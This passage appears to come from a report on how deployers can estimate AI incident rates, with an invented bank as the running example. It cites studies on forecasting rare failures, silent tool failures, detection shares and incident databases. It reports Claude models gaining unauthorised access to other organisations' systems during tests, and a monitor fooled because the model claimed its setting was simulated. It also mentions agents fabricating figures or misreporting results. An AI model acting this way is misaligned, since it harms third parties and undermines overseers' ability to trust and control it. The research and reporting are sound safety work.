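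For the bank, the more serious problem is that its own safeguards determine the ratio of near misses to harms. If it loosens the filter, more wrong answers reach customers, so near misses fall while harm rises. A manager who watched only the near misses would conclude that the assistant had improved. The bank can reasonably use the near-miss count to judge which model version makes fewer errors, as long as it keeps its filter, staffing and definitions the same during the comparison.

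A better-established use of near misses, which requires no ratio, is to find weaknesses that could later cause large incidents. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* describes how aviation and nuclear power companies study small incidents for this purpose. A single blocked answer about loan fees can lead the bank's engineer to the failed lookup behind it, whether such answers cause harm one time in ten or one in a thousand.

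### Forecasting rare failures from test queries

A deployer can also test its system and extrapolate from the results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a small test, even if that test produced no failures.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability p of producing the bad behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. Even a query that looks safe in a single test may have a p of one in a thousand. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten test queries with the highest scores. They then fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it, and extend the line to queries rarer than any in the test. They use a straight line because, according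 to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the upper tail of a broad class of distributions is close to straight on such a scale.

Suppose the invented bank tests 1,000 questions. One question in 100 draws out a harmful answer at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst of the 1,000 does so 1% of the time. If p is the probability of a harmful answer, −log p falls by a third between these two points, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −log p falls by a third again each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The worst question in 10,000 would then draw out a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 would do so 13% of the time.

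To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about fifty, so some of the misses were very large.

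These results hold for test queries drawn from the same distribution as the later ones, and for deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on more natural data, using toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show mathematically that this can happen if a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set but present in deployment, because the line then describes only the common kinds. The forecast can also be too low if the riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line.

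Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until its worst failures follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A bank that rents its model usually can't retrain it. The bank can make its test set more varied, but only with the kinds of question that somebody has thought of or asked.

Small differences in wording can also change how often a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time when asked one paraphrase of the same question. They sampled from a version of the model that they had deliberately made less safe, then reweighted each answer by how likely the original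 model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights. A deployer without that access has to pay for the repeated sampling.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, extrapolate less and use more data. They take real conversations from an earlier deployment, remove everything after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Their forecast is the share of these replies that are bad. Across three GPT-5-series releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on the calculator trick, which they predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and measured at 35.2.

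A deployer can take some reassurance from how well a much simpler forecast did, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4 and was no more accurate overall. Where the rate changed by at least half, simulation was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. The invented bank could run its stored conversations through a new version before switching, mainly to catch large changes. It would still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

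### The case for borrowing other deployers' incidents

Suppose fourteen other banks of the same size share their records with the invented bank, and the fifteen together have 30 incidents in 6 million conversations. The interval for the shared rate is 0.34 to 0.71 per 100,000 conversations. The bank gets in one year the precision it would need fifteen years to reach alone. The combined record also has a 45% chance of containing one of the €500,000 losses, compared with 4% for the bank's own record.

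This argument depends on the premise that other deployers' incidents are informative about one's own. The calculation uses the strictest form of that premise, that all fifteen banks have the same true rate. If about half of them had a rate of 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the pooled estimate would still be near 0.5, with a similarly narrow interval, but it would be wrong for every bank.

People who seem to do the same job can differ in this way. The McGill notes discuss 708 bus drivers in Northern Ireland who had 1,623 accidents in three years, or 2.29 each. If the drivers had been equally prone to accidents, about 72 would have had none. In fact 117 had none, and more drivers than expected had five or more. The average, though precise, described many drivers badly.

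Sheahan and Carroll tested a version of the premise for language models. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then used the rates of bad behaviour in those replies to predict the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old and came from other users. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks, than for the other kinds. One of the six was lying about its tools.

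This test used the same model throughout, and only the conversations differed. Another bank's incidents may also come from a different model with different instructions and filters, so they could be misleading in more ways. The less similar the deployments are, the less weight the pool's rate deserves relative to the bank's own. For example, a bank whose assistant can move money would learn little about its incident rate from banks whose assistants only answer questions.

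## Incidents that a deployer's own log misses

The invented bank's interval of 0.06 to 1.8 incidents per 100,000 conversations rests on the assumption that every harmed customer complained. In practice, a failure enters the log only if somebody notices it, recognises that the assistant caused it, and writes it down.

The customer who repaid her loan early may overlook the fee on her statement, or see it and assume that she misread the terms. If she calls the bank, an employee may refund the fee as a billing error without asking why she thought repayment was free. In each case, the bank has no record of an incident.

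Losses at each step compound. Suppose customers or staff notice 60% of the harms, the bank traces 80% of those to the assistant, and employees log five out of six of the cases they trace. The detection share is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 5/6, or 40%, even though each step retains at least 60% of the cases that reach it.

### Failures that look like successes

The failed lookup in the loan case left an error code that an engineer could search for. The failure would have been much harder to find if the service had returned an empty or wrong result without an error. In this kind of failure, which engineers call a *silent failure*, the assistant receives what looks like a valid answer and passes on something plausible but false.

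Li and Guo (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested how commercial online services respond to faulty requests from AI agents. They sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a service stated its rules for valid requests in machine-checkable form, it returned an honest error in all 111 cases. When the rules existed only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. Li and Guo then had agents work with the replies. The agents noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% they wrongly told the user there was nothing to find, and in another 12% they invented a figure.

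According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), fabrication happens when an agent first accepts faulty data, before it retries anything or drifts from its task. The log may therefore show no repeated attempts or other signs of trouble. A deployer can make some of these failures visible by letting the agent say that it can't answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect result still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time. Adding a short instruction that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, though the figure ranged from 0 to 59% depending on the model. The instruction had no effect without the warning. If the bank's assistant says that it can't determine the fee, the bank can count that response in its log.

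Silent failures can last a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 of them over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which Wu operates. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. In one, an encoding fault filled a store of notes with error messages. The language model meant to find themes in the notes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

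The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. Wu left out failures that were immediately apparent, and nobody could include those still undetected, so the 70% is not a share of everything that went wrong. The data also come from a single system with a single human operator. But that operator read the output as a user would, and few people at a bank read its assistant's conversations that way.

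### Monitors and people

Microsoft has far more data on how failures come to light. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024. It includes only incidents that engineers had resolved or contained, and compares them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

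| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents detected by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' detections | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's detections | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The monitors for generative AI missed more incidents, leaving people to find them, and also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues give two main reasons: almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A typical monitor raises an alert if, say, more than 4% of requests fail within an hour, but a request that produces a fluent wrong answer doesn't count as a failure. Among the high-severity AI incidents that the researchers examined in detail, 14.5% involved bad output or a malfunctioning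 content filter while the service appeared to be working, and users often reported the bad output.

These figures come from one company, a cloud provider rather than a deployer. Most of the high-severity incidents were slow services or failed deployments, not harm to a customer. Monitoring may also have improved since early 2024. The 38.3% is good evidence of gaps in automated monitoring, which is what Sidhu and colleagues cite it for. But it doesn't show what share of all incidents were detected, because Microsoft's database can't include incidents that neither people nor monitors detected. The invented bank can conclude that it needs a way for customers and staff to report failures, but it can't tell from these figures how many it would still miss.

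### What hospitals learned about voluntary reports

Hospitals can measure what their reporting systems miss, because a reviewer can read a patient's record and find harm that nobody reported. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), began with harm that reviewers had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured that harm.

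Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports hospitals' answers about 266 events. The hospitals had captured 35% of the events and missed 49%. Their answers were unclear for the other 16%, so the share they captured was between 35% and 51%. They were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, which was the most common reason for missing them. OR Manager (2025) adds that 20% of the explanations were that staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's underlying condition, and 8% were that the hospital's systems should have flagged it. A bank employee could make the same mistakes by treating a wrongly advised customer as merely confused, or by assuming that the assistant's monitors would have caught the error.

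Those results cover all of a hospital's detection methods together, and voluntary reports alone do much worse. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports found about 4% as many adverse events as searches using "triggers", which are clues, such as an abnormal laboratory value, that a record needs close reading. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a search with 21 triggers found adverse drug events at a rate of 28.75%, compared with 0.77% for voluntary reports. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, estimated that a dedicated group of monitored patients revealed 75% of cases, while the database of spontaneous reports revealed 6.1%.

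Record review, however, is an imperfect way to measure harm. In *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, reviewers applied two versions of a review tool to 100 patients' records each. They found one adverse event with one version and 30 with the other. If a deployer audits its own conversations, its detection share will likewise depend on how its auditors define and look for harm.

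Even people who recognise an error often don't report it. Of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals, 49% had experienced an error and 71% had not reported it, according to a survey cited in *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*. In the *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, 45.1% of junior doctors said that reporting takes time, 32.5% did not know what to report, and only 6.3% expected punishment. Fear was much more common in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, where 60.7% of staff did not want to get into trouble and 59.2% worried about legal action. The last two surveys questioned different professions in different ways, so they can't show which motive matters more.

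Getting no response from managers also discourages people from reporting. In interviews for *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, a midwife said she could not recall any response to the recommendations in her reports. Staff there said that feedback and visible changes motivated them to report. At little cost, the invented bank could add a report button beside each conversation, give employees a short list of what counts as an incident or near miss, and reply to everyone who reports one. Employees also need to know that a report about the assistant won't count against them.

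If these remedies work, the log will get longer without any increase in harm. According to TechTarget, the inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. If the two reports are comparable, the share that hospitals captured rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%, so a hospital with the same amount of harm as before would have recorded 2.5 to 3.6 times as many events. Similarly, a bank that improves its reporting in March can't attribute a change in its incident rate after March to the assistant alone.

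### Searching old logs after another company's disclosure

Sometimes an organisation already has evidence of an incident in its files, but nobody has looked for it. This happened at Anthropic in 2026, where the evidence came from the company's own tests of its models rather than from a customer's deployment.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.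 Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the incidents at the time, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had relied on an agentic search, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The incident was in that set, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

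Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gets the order wrong, since Anthropic already knew of all four. The larger scan mainly gave Anthropic more reason to think it hadn't missed any others that serious.

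METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The result is useful, but Anthropic's first scan also missed the January incident.

Automated reviewers can also be misled by what they read. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that reviewed the models' written reasoning after the fact would have missed one, because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. If the invented bank uses a language model to screen its conversations, the screening model should compare the assistant's answer with the customer's actual contract rather than rely on the assistant's claim that it checked.

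The episode shows how a shared record can improve a private one. Anthropic couldn't learn from OpenAI's report how often its own models had done such things, but it learned what to search for, and within two days it had found incidents that had been in its files for up to three months. The invented bank could likewise search its own log for similar incidents whenever another bank's chatbot makes the news.

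A year of the deployer's conversations is less than a twentieth of what Claude reviewed in the second pass, so cost is unlikely to prevent a search. But Anthropic still had its transcripts from January, while a deployer that deletes its logs after 30 days could search only the last month. Internet access also leaves addresses that a simple program can find, whereas a false statement about a loan fee looks like a true one unless the log includes the contract. And a search prompted by one report finds only failures that resemble the reported one.

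Deployers have less incentive to search for incidents than one might hope. The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, so a company that doesn't look has less to report.

### Estimating the detection share

If the invented bank knew that its detection share was 40%, it could correct its figures by dividing them by 0.4. Two confirmed incidents would imply about five. The estimated rate would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 per 100,000 conversations, and the 95% interval would become 0.15 to 4.5. After a year with no confirmed incidents, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.9 per 100,000 instead of 0.75.

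Finding out that the share is 40% is the hard part. After studying one English hospital's reporting system, researchers at the University of York suggested that healthcare organisations should routinely review samples of medical records. This is practical because harm in hospitals is common; the 2016 review cited in the Estonian study put adverse events at 30–35% of admissions. But the bank's five incidents amount to one in 80,000 conversations. If its staff read 2,000 conversations at random, they would have a 97.5% chance of finding no incidents. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five, they would need to read about 180,000.

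The bank therefore has to target its reading or automate it. If all five incidents were among the 20,000 conversations about loans, a random sample of 2,000 of those would have a 41% chance of including at least one. It would be better to have a program extend the engineer's search for failed lookups to include lookups that returned nothing. This is the bank's equivalent of a hospital trigger, and it might leave few enough conversations for staff to read them all. A general-purpose screen of all 400,000 conversations would cover more kinds of failure, but if it wrongly flagged just 1% of them, staff would have to sort through 4,000 false alarms to find at most five incidents.

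The bank can measure how well a screen works by planting errors. Suppose it runs 50 made-up conversations containing known wrong answers through the screen, which flags 20. The screen's detection share is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 55%. If the bank's two incidents had come from this screen alone, they would imply about four to eight actual incidents. Wu used a similar method, deliberately breaking the assistant system to see whether each check would fire, and discovered that 67 checks had been running empty code for months. Planted errors measure a screen accurately only if they are about as hard to spot as real ones, and the people who write them know only the kinds of error that have already been found.

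### Using the overlap between two channels

A deployer with two separate ways of finding failures can estimate how many it missed by checking how many failures both found. Biologists developed this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of them turn up in a second catch.

Two incidents are too few for this, so suppose the bank counts every wrong answer about loans that reached a customer in a year, whether or not it did harm. Customers and staff report 30. An automated screen finds 20, and employees confirm each one. Twelve are on both lists. The screen thus found 12 of the 30 reported errors, or 40%. If it found 40% of all errors, its 20 finds imply a total of 50:

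total ≈ 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two lists contain 38 different errors out of an estimated 50, so about 12 are missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives an equivalent formula for the missing cases: the number found only by one source times the number found only by the other, divided by the number found by both. For the bank, that is 18 × 8 / 12 = 12. The combined log has a detection share of 38/50, or 76%, compared with 60% for reports alone.

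The estimate is rough because there are so few cases. A small-sample version, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) attributes to Chapman, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives a total of 49 errors, with an approximate 95% interval of 38 (the number already found) to 61.

The estimate also depends on employees having confirmed what the screen found. If five of the 20 had been false alarms and nobody had checked, the bank would have overestimated its errors by a third, because the correct calculation would have been 30 × 15 / 12, or about 38.

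The calculation assumes that the two channels are *independent*, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. If employees told the screening team which conversations customers had complained about, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If the team skipped conversations that already had a complaint, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

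In the Bohol study, which estimated unrecorded deaths, two official sources depended so heavily on each other that the researchers merged them into one and compared it with church records. The bank could similarly merge customers' complaints with reports from the employees who take their calls. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't assess the dependence between two sources without a third. The bank's third source might be a review of refunds.

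Software engineers already treat each inspector as a separate channel to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) extends the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, but uses only synthetic data.

The bank should worry most about dependence that comes from the errors themselves. Customers and screening programs both tend to catch blatant errors and miss plausible ones. Suppose there were 50 wrong answers that either channel could recognise and another 50 so plausible that neither could. The counts would still be 30, 20 and 12, and the estimate would still be 50, half the true number. The bank would do better to treat its estimate as a minimum.

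## Which incidents reach shared databases

A wrong answer that nobody notices appears in neither the bank's own log nor a public database. One that the bank does notice reaches a public database only if somebody tells an outsider and the database's editors or software pick up the story. Public databases therefore miss most of what deployers' logs miss, and much more. Occasionally an incident becomes public before the deployer knows about it, as with the fatal crash that Ford learned about from social media.

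### Six filters

In an appendix to their framework, Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. They give no figures, so the percentages below are invented. They show the share of cases that pass each filter for two kinds of failure by banks' assistants. The first three percentages for the wrong answers are those used to calculate the 40% detection share of the invented bank's log.

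| Filter | What has to happen | Wrong answer about a loan fee | Abusive reply to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | 60% | 95% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 80% | 100% |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 83% | 95% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 2% | 60% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 90% |
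| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 90% | 100% |
| All six | | 0.36% | 49% |

Suppose that in one year, across all banks, 1,000 customers lose money because of wrong answers about fees and 10 customers receive abusive replies. The database would contain about four of the fee cases and five of the abuse cases. A reader would think the two failures were about equally common, although the fee cases are a hundred times as common.

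Disclosure makes an abusive reply 30 times as likely to get into a shared database, and the other five filters together contribute a factor of about 4.5. Because the filters multiply, small errors in estimating them compound into a large one. If each of the six guesses were 1.5 times too high, the product would be about 11 times too high.

Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include harms that are sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, especially if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. One of their examples is a US chatbot whose shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They see a moderate chance that a database will include cases of algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits and failures uncovered by academic surveys.

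The paper's example of a harm that is unlikely to reach a shared database is close to the invented bank's business. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. A bank should therefore not be reassured if it searches the databases for discrimination in lending and finds little.

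These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Outsiders can measure the gap only where a more complete record exists. In California, for example, AIID's monthly count of self-driving incidents barely followed the official count of collisions.

### Who submits incidents, and how to find them again

Which incidents reach the AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on a fairly small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about rather than searching for them, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to follow foreign news.

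Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, add that most submitters have sent only one report, while a handful have sent hundreds. The most prolific are current or former editors of the database. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and warn that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from them. Even the incidents in the database received uneven press attention, ranging from one to 58 reports each.

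The scope filter also lets in entries that a deployer might not want to count. Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and suicide included 12 AIID entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give bad answers, and three were general stories about many users.

An incident can pass all six filters and still be hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers in AIID, which then held 721 incidents. The database had no filter for these harms, so Ledford searched the news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the results. The searches returned about 127 incidents, of which 57 concerned labour. "Workplace" found the most relevant incidents, 22 of the 57, while "scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant. The search would have missed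 any relevant incident that matched none of the seven terms.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, labels incidents that affect workers, and Ledford found 600 of them in the United States over 19 months. But the label covers both people whose jobs AI changes and the engineers who build it. Many of these incidents were in arts and entertainment, and AIM marked 70% of those as future threats rather than harm that had already happened. The press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily, and Ledford warns that a news-based tracker may over-represent sectors that get such coverage. If the invented bank compared sectors by their number of entries, it would partly measure how much journalists write about each.

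People also disagree about which entries are relevant. Mengesha and colleagues asked several people to decide whether AIID entries matched a question about chatbots or one about injuries involving autonomous vehicles. Their average agreement was 0.68 for chatbots and 0.56 for vehicle injuries, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with one another, but the test had too few raters to prove much. A bank that counts other companies' incidents should write down its inclusion rule first and have two people apply it separately.

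### What companies disclose themselves

Databases would depend less on journalists if companies described their own failures. AIID's editors have tried to get developers and deployers to do so, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began have a response. Some responses only acknowledge the incident.

A detailed public account can be very useful. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, because regulators had published their investigations. Most incidents in AIID have no such investigation.

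Companies listed on US stock exchanges have less choice about what to disclose, because securities law requires them to report risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two studies from autumn 2026 compared AI incidents with the companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and linked 307 to a US-listed company. They then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident. Only four of the 307 were identifiable in the filings, and three more appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For 278 incidents, the filings discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, and only 84 of these matched both. The search probably missed few disclosures, because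 they found no more when they read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents.

The incidents that companies disclosed had usually affected their accounts or led to legal or regulatory proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million from its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 least severe, counting those that appeared only through a legal consequence. These numbers are too small to tell whether severe harm to people makes disclosure more likely.

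Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk involved in an incident before it occurred. In half of the 1,901 cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as false answers or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

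Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies had warned of the risk type beforehand in only 24% of cases where they merely deployed the system, compared with 58% where they provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products.

Both studies begin with incidents that had already become public, so neither can show how many never become public. They also don't independently confirm each other, because both use AIID, and a few companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Tesla, account for about three-quarters of the incidents in each. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search blogs or press releases, where a company may have explained an incident it left out of its filings. Still, if companies leave out incidents that newspapers have covered,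 they seem unlikely to volunteer those that no outsider knows about.

The hypothetical bank would learn little about its peers' assistants from those peers' filings. None of the ten companies with the most incidents in Chincholikar and Chawla's sample is a bank, and the listed company was purely the deployer in only 14 of the 307 cases.

### A regulator's database with gaps of its own

A regulator can require incident reports instead of relying on news coverage. The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report adverse events, while health professionals, patients and carers may do so voluntarily, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026). Anyone can download the reports from the agency's MAUDE database.

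Hospitals and clinics, the deployers in this case, file very few of the reports in MAUDE. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts health facilities' share at about 0.5% and voluntary reporters' at about 0.7%, counting all medical devices, not just those with AI. Medical institutions in Israel file between 3.3% and 8.6% of reports there, so a share as low as MAUDE's isn't inevitable. MAUDE's accounts of what happened at the bedside come mostly from device manufacturers.

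The reports also lack detail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined reports on AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 through 2023. Much of the data was missing, including some entire fields, and the remaining entries were often vague or wrong. The reports contained nothing about the models' training and validation data, which is a source of some of the most serious risks, according to the study.

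Researchers have trouble finding reports about AI devices because the standard naming system has no codes for AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards* had to screen reports by hand after automated text analysis proved too inaccurate. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) searched for reports by manufacturer and device name. The problem category closest to AI failures also included ordinary software faults.

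News-based databases favor dramatic harm because journalists select for it, but most reports in one analysis of the FDA's MAUDE database described something less serious. The analysis, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), covered 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm, 9% consequences for the delivery of care and 4% near misses, so at least 71% described none of these. The review still concludes that such reports can't provide a reliable estimate of how often harm occurs. It also cites a finding that 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates, so an old report may describe a version no longer in use.

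If a banking regulator set up a similar database and relied on model developers to fill it, the database would probably have similar gaps. Developers would report malfunctions they knew about, but they would rarely learn that a bank's customer had paid an unexpected fee.

### What the law adds and withholds

Several laws now require reports of AI incidents or of events that may include them. Few of these laws apply to ordinary deployers, and the AI-specific ones don't give deployers access to other organisations' reports.

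| Rule | Who must report | Must deployers report? | Can other deployers read the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | No | No duty to publish |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | No | No duty to publish |
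| US order on self-driving crashes | Named manufacturers and operators | Only the named operators | Yes |
| US securities law | Listed companies | Only what matters to investors | Yes |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, with an outer limit of 15 days from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives shorter limits of ten days if the incident may have caused a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible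 disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The invented bank's assistant, which only answers questions, would probably not count as high-risk, but it would if the bank used it to assess customers' creditworthiness. For sectors that already have equivalent duties, the Commission's draft guidance proposes limiting Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights.

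Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives no separate date for Article 73, so formally it already applies. But amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the duties of those systems' deployers. Both now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover. The Commission had not published its final guidance on the article by summer 2026.

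Once the reports arrive, other deployers won't be able to learn from them directly. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. The Omnibus centralises some of this work. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's AI Office will receive serious-incident reports and will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

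California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are even narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they apply only to a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The invented bank's two incidents would fall far below these thresholds even if the laws applied to banks. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction besides the EU and these two states that required reports specifically about AI incidents, although sector rules such as the crash order cover some of these incidents.

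*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), prompted by New York's new regulation, called in October for independent incident reporting with a wider scope. It points out that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many for finance and business operations. The two state laws do not require a company that only uses such a tool to report its failures.

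The United States had no central federal database of AI incidents in December 2025, although several organisations were calling for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Allmendinger and colleagues add that the SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specifically for AI. Listed companies do have to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, so a serious attack on a listed bank's assistant could become public that way, but a wrong answer about a fee would not.

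### Can a biased database guide a deployer?

Because incidents pass through so many filters, public databases are useless for some predictions of harm, such as which failures will be most common. Their cases are not a random sample, and the share they miss is unknown and differs from one kind of harm to another. In the example of the six filters, the database contained five abusive replies and four wrong answers about fees. A bank that set its priorities by those counts would have neglected the wrong answers about fees, which were much more common.

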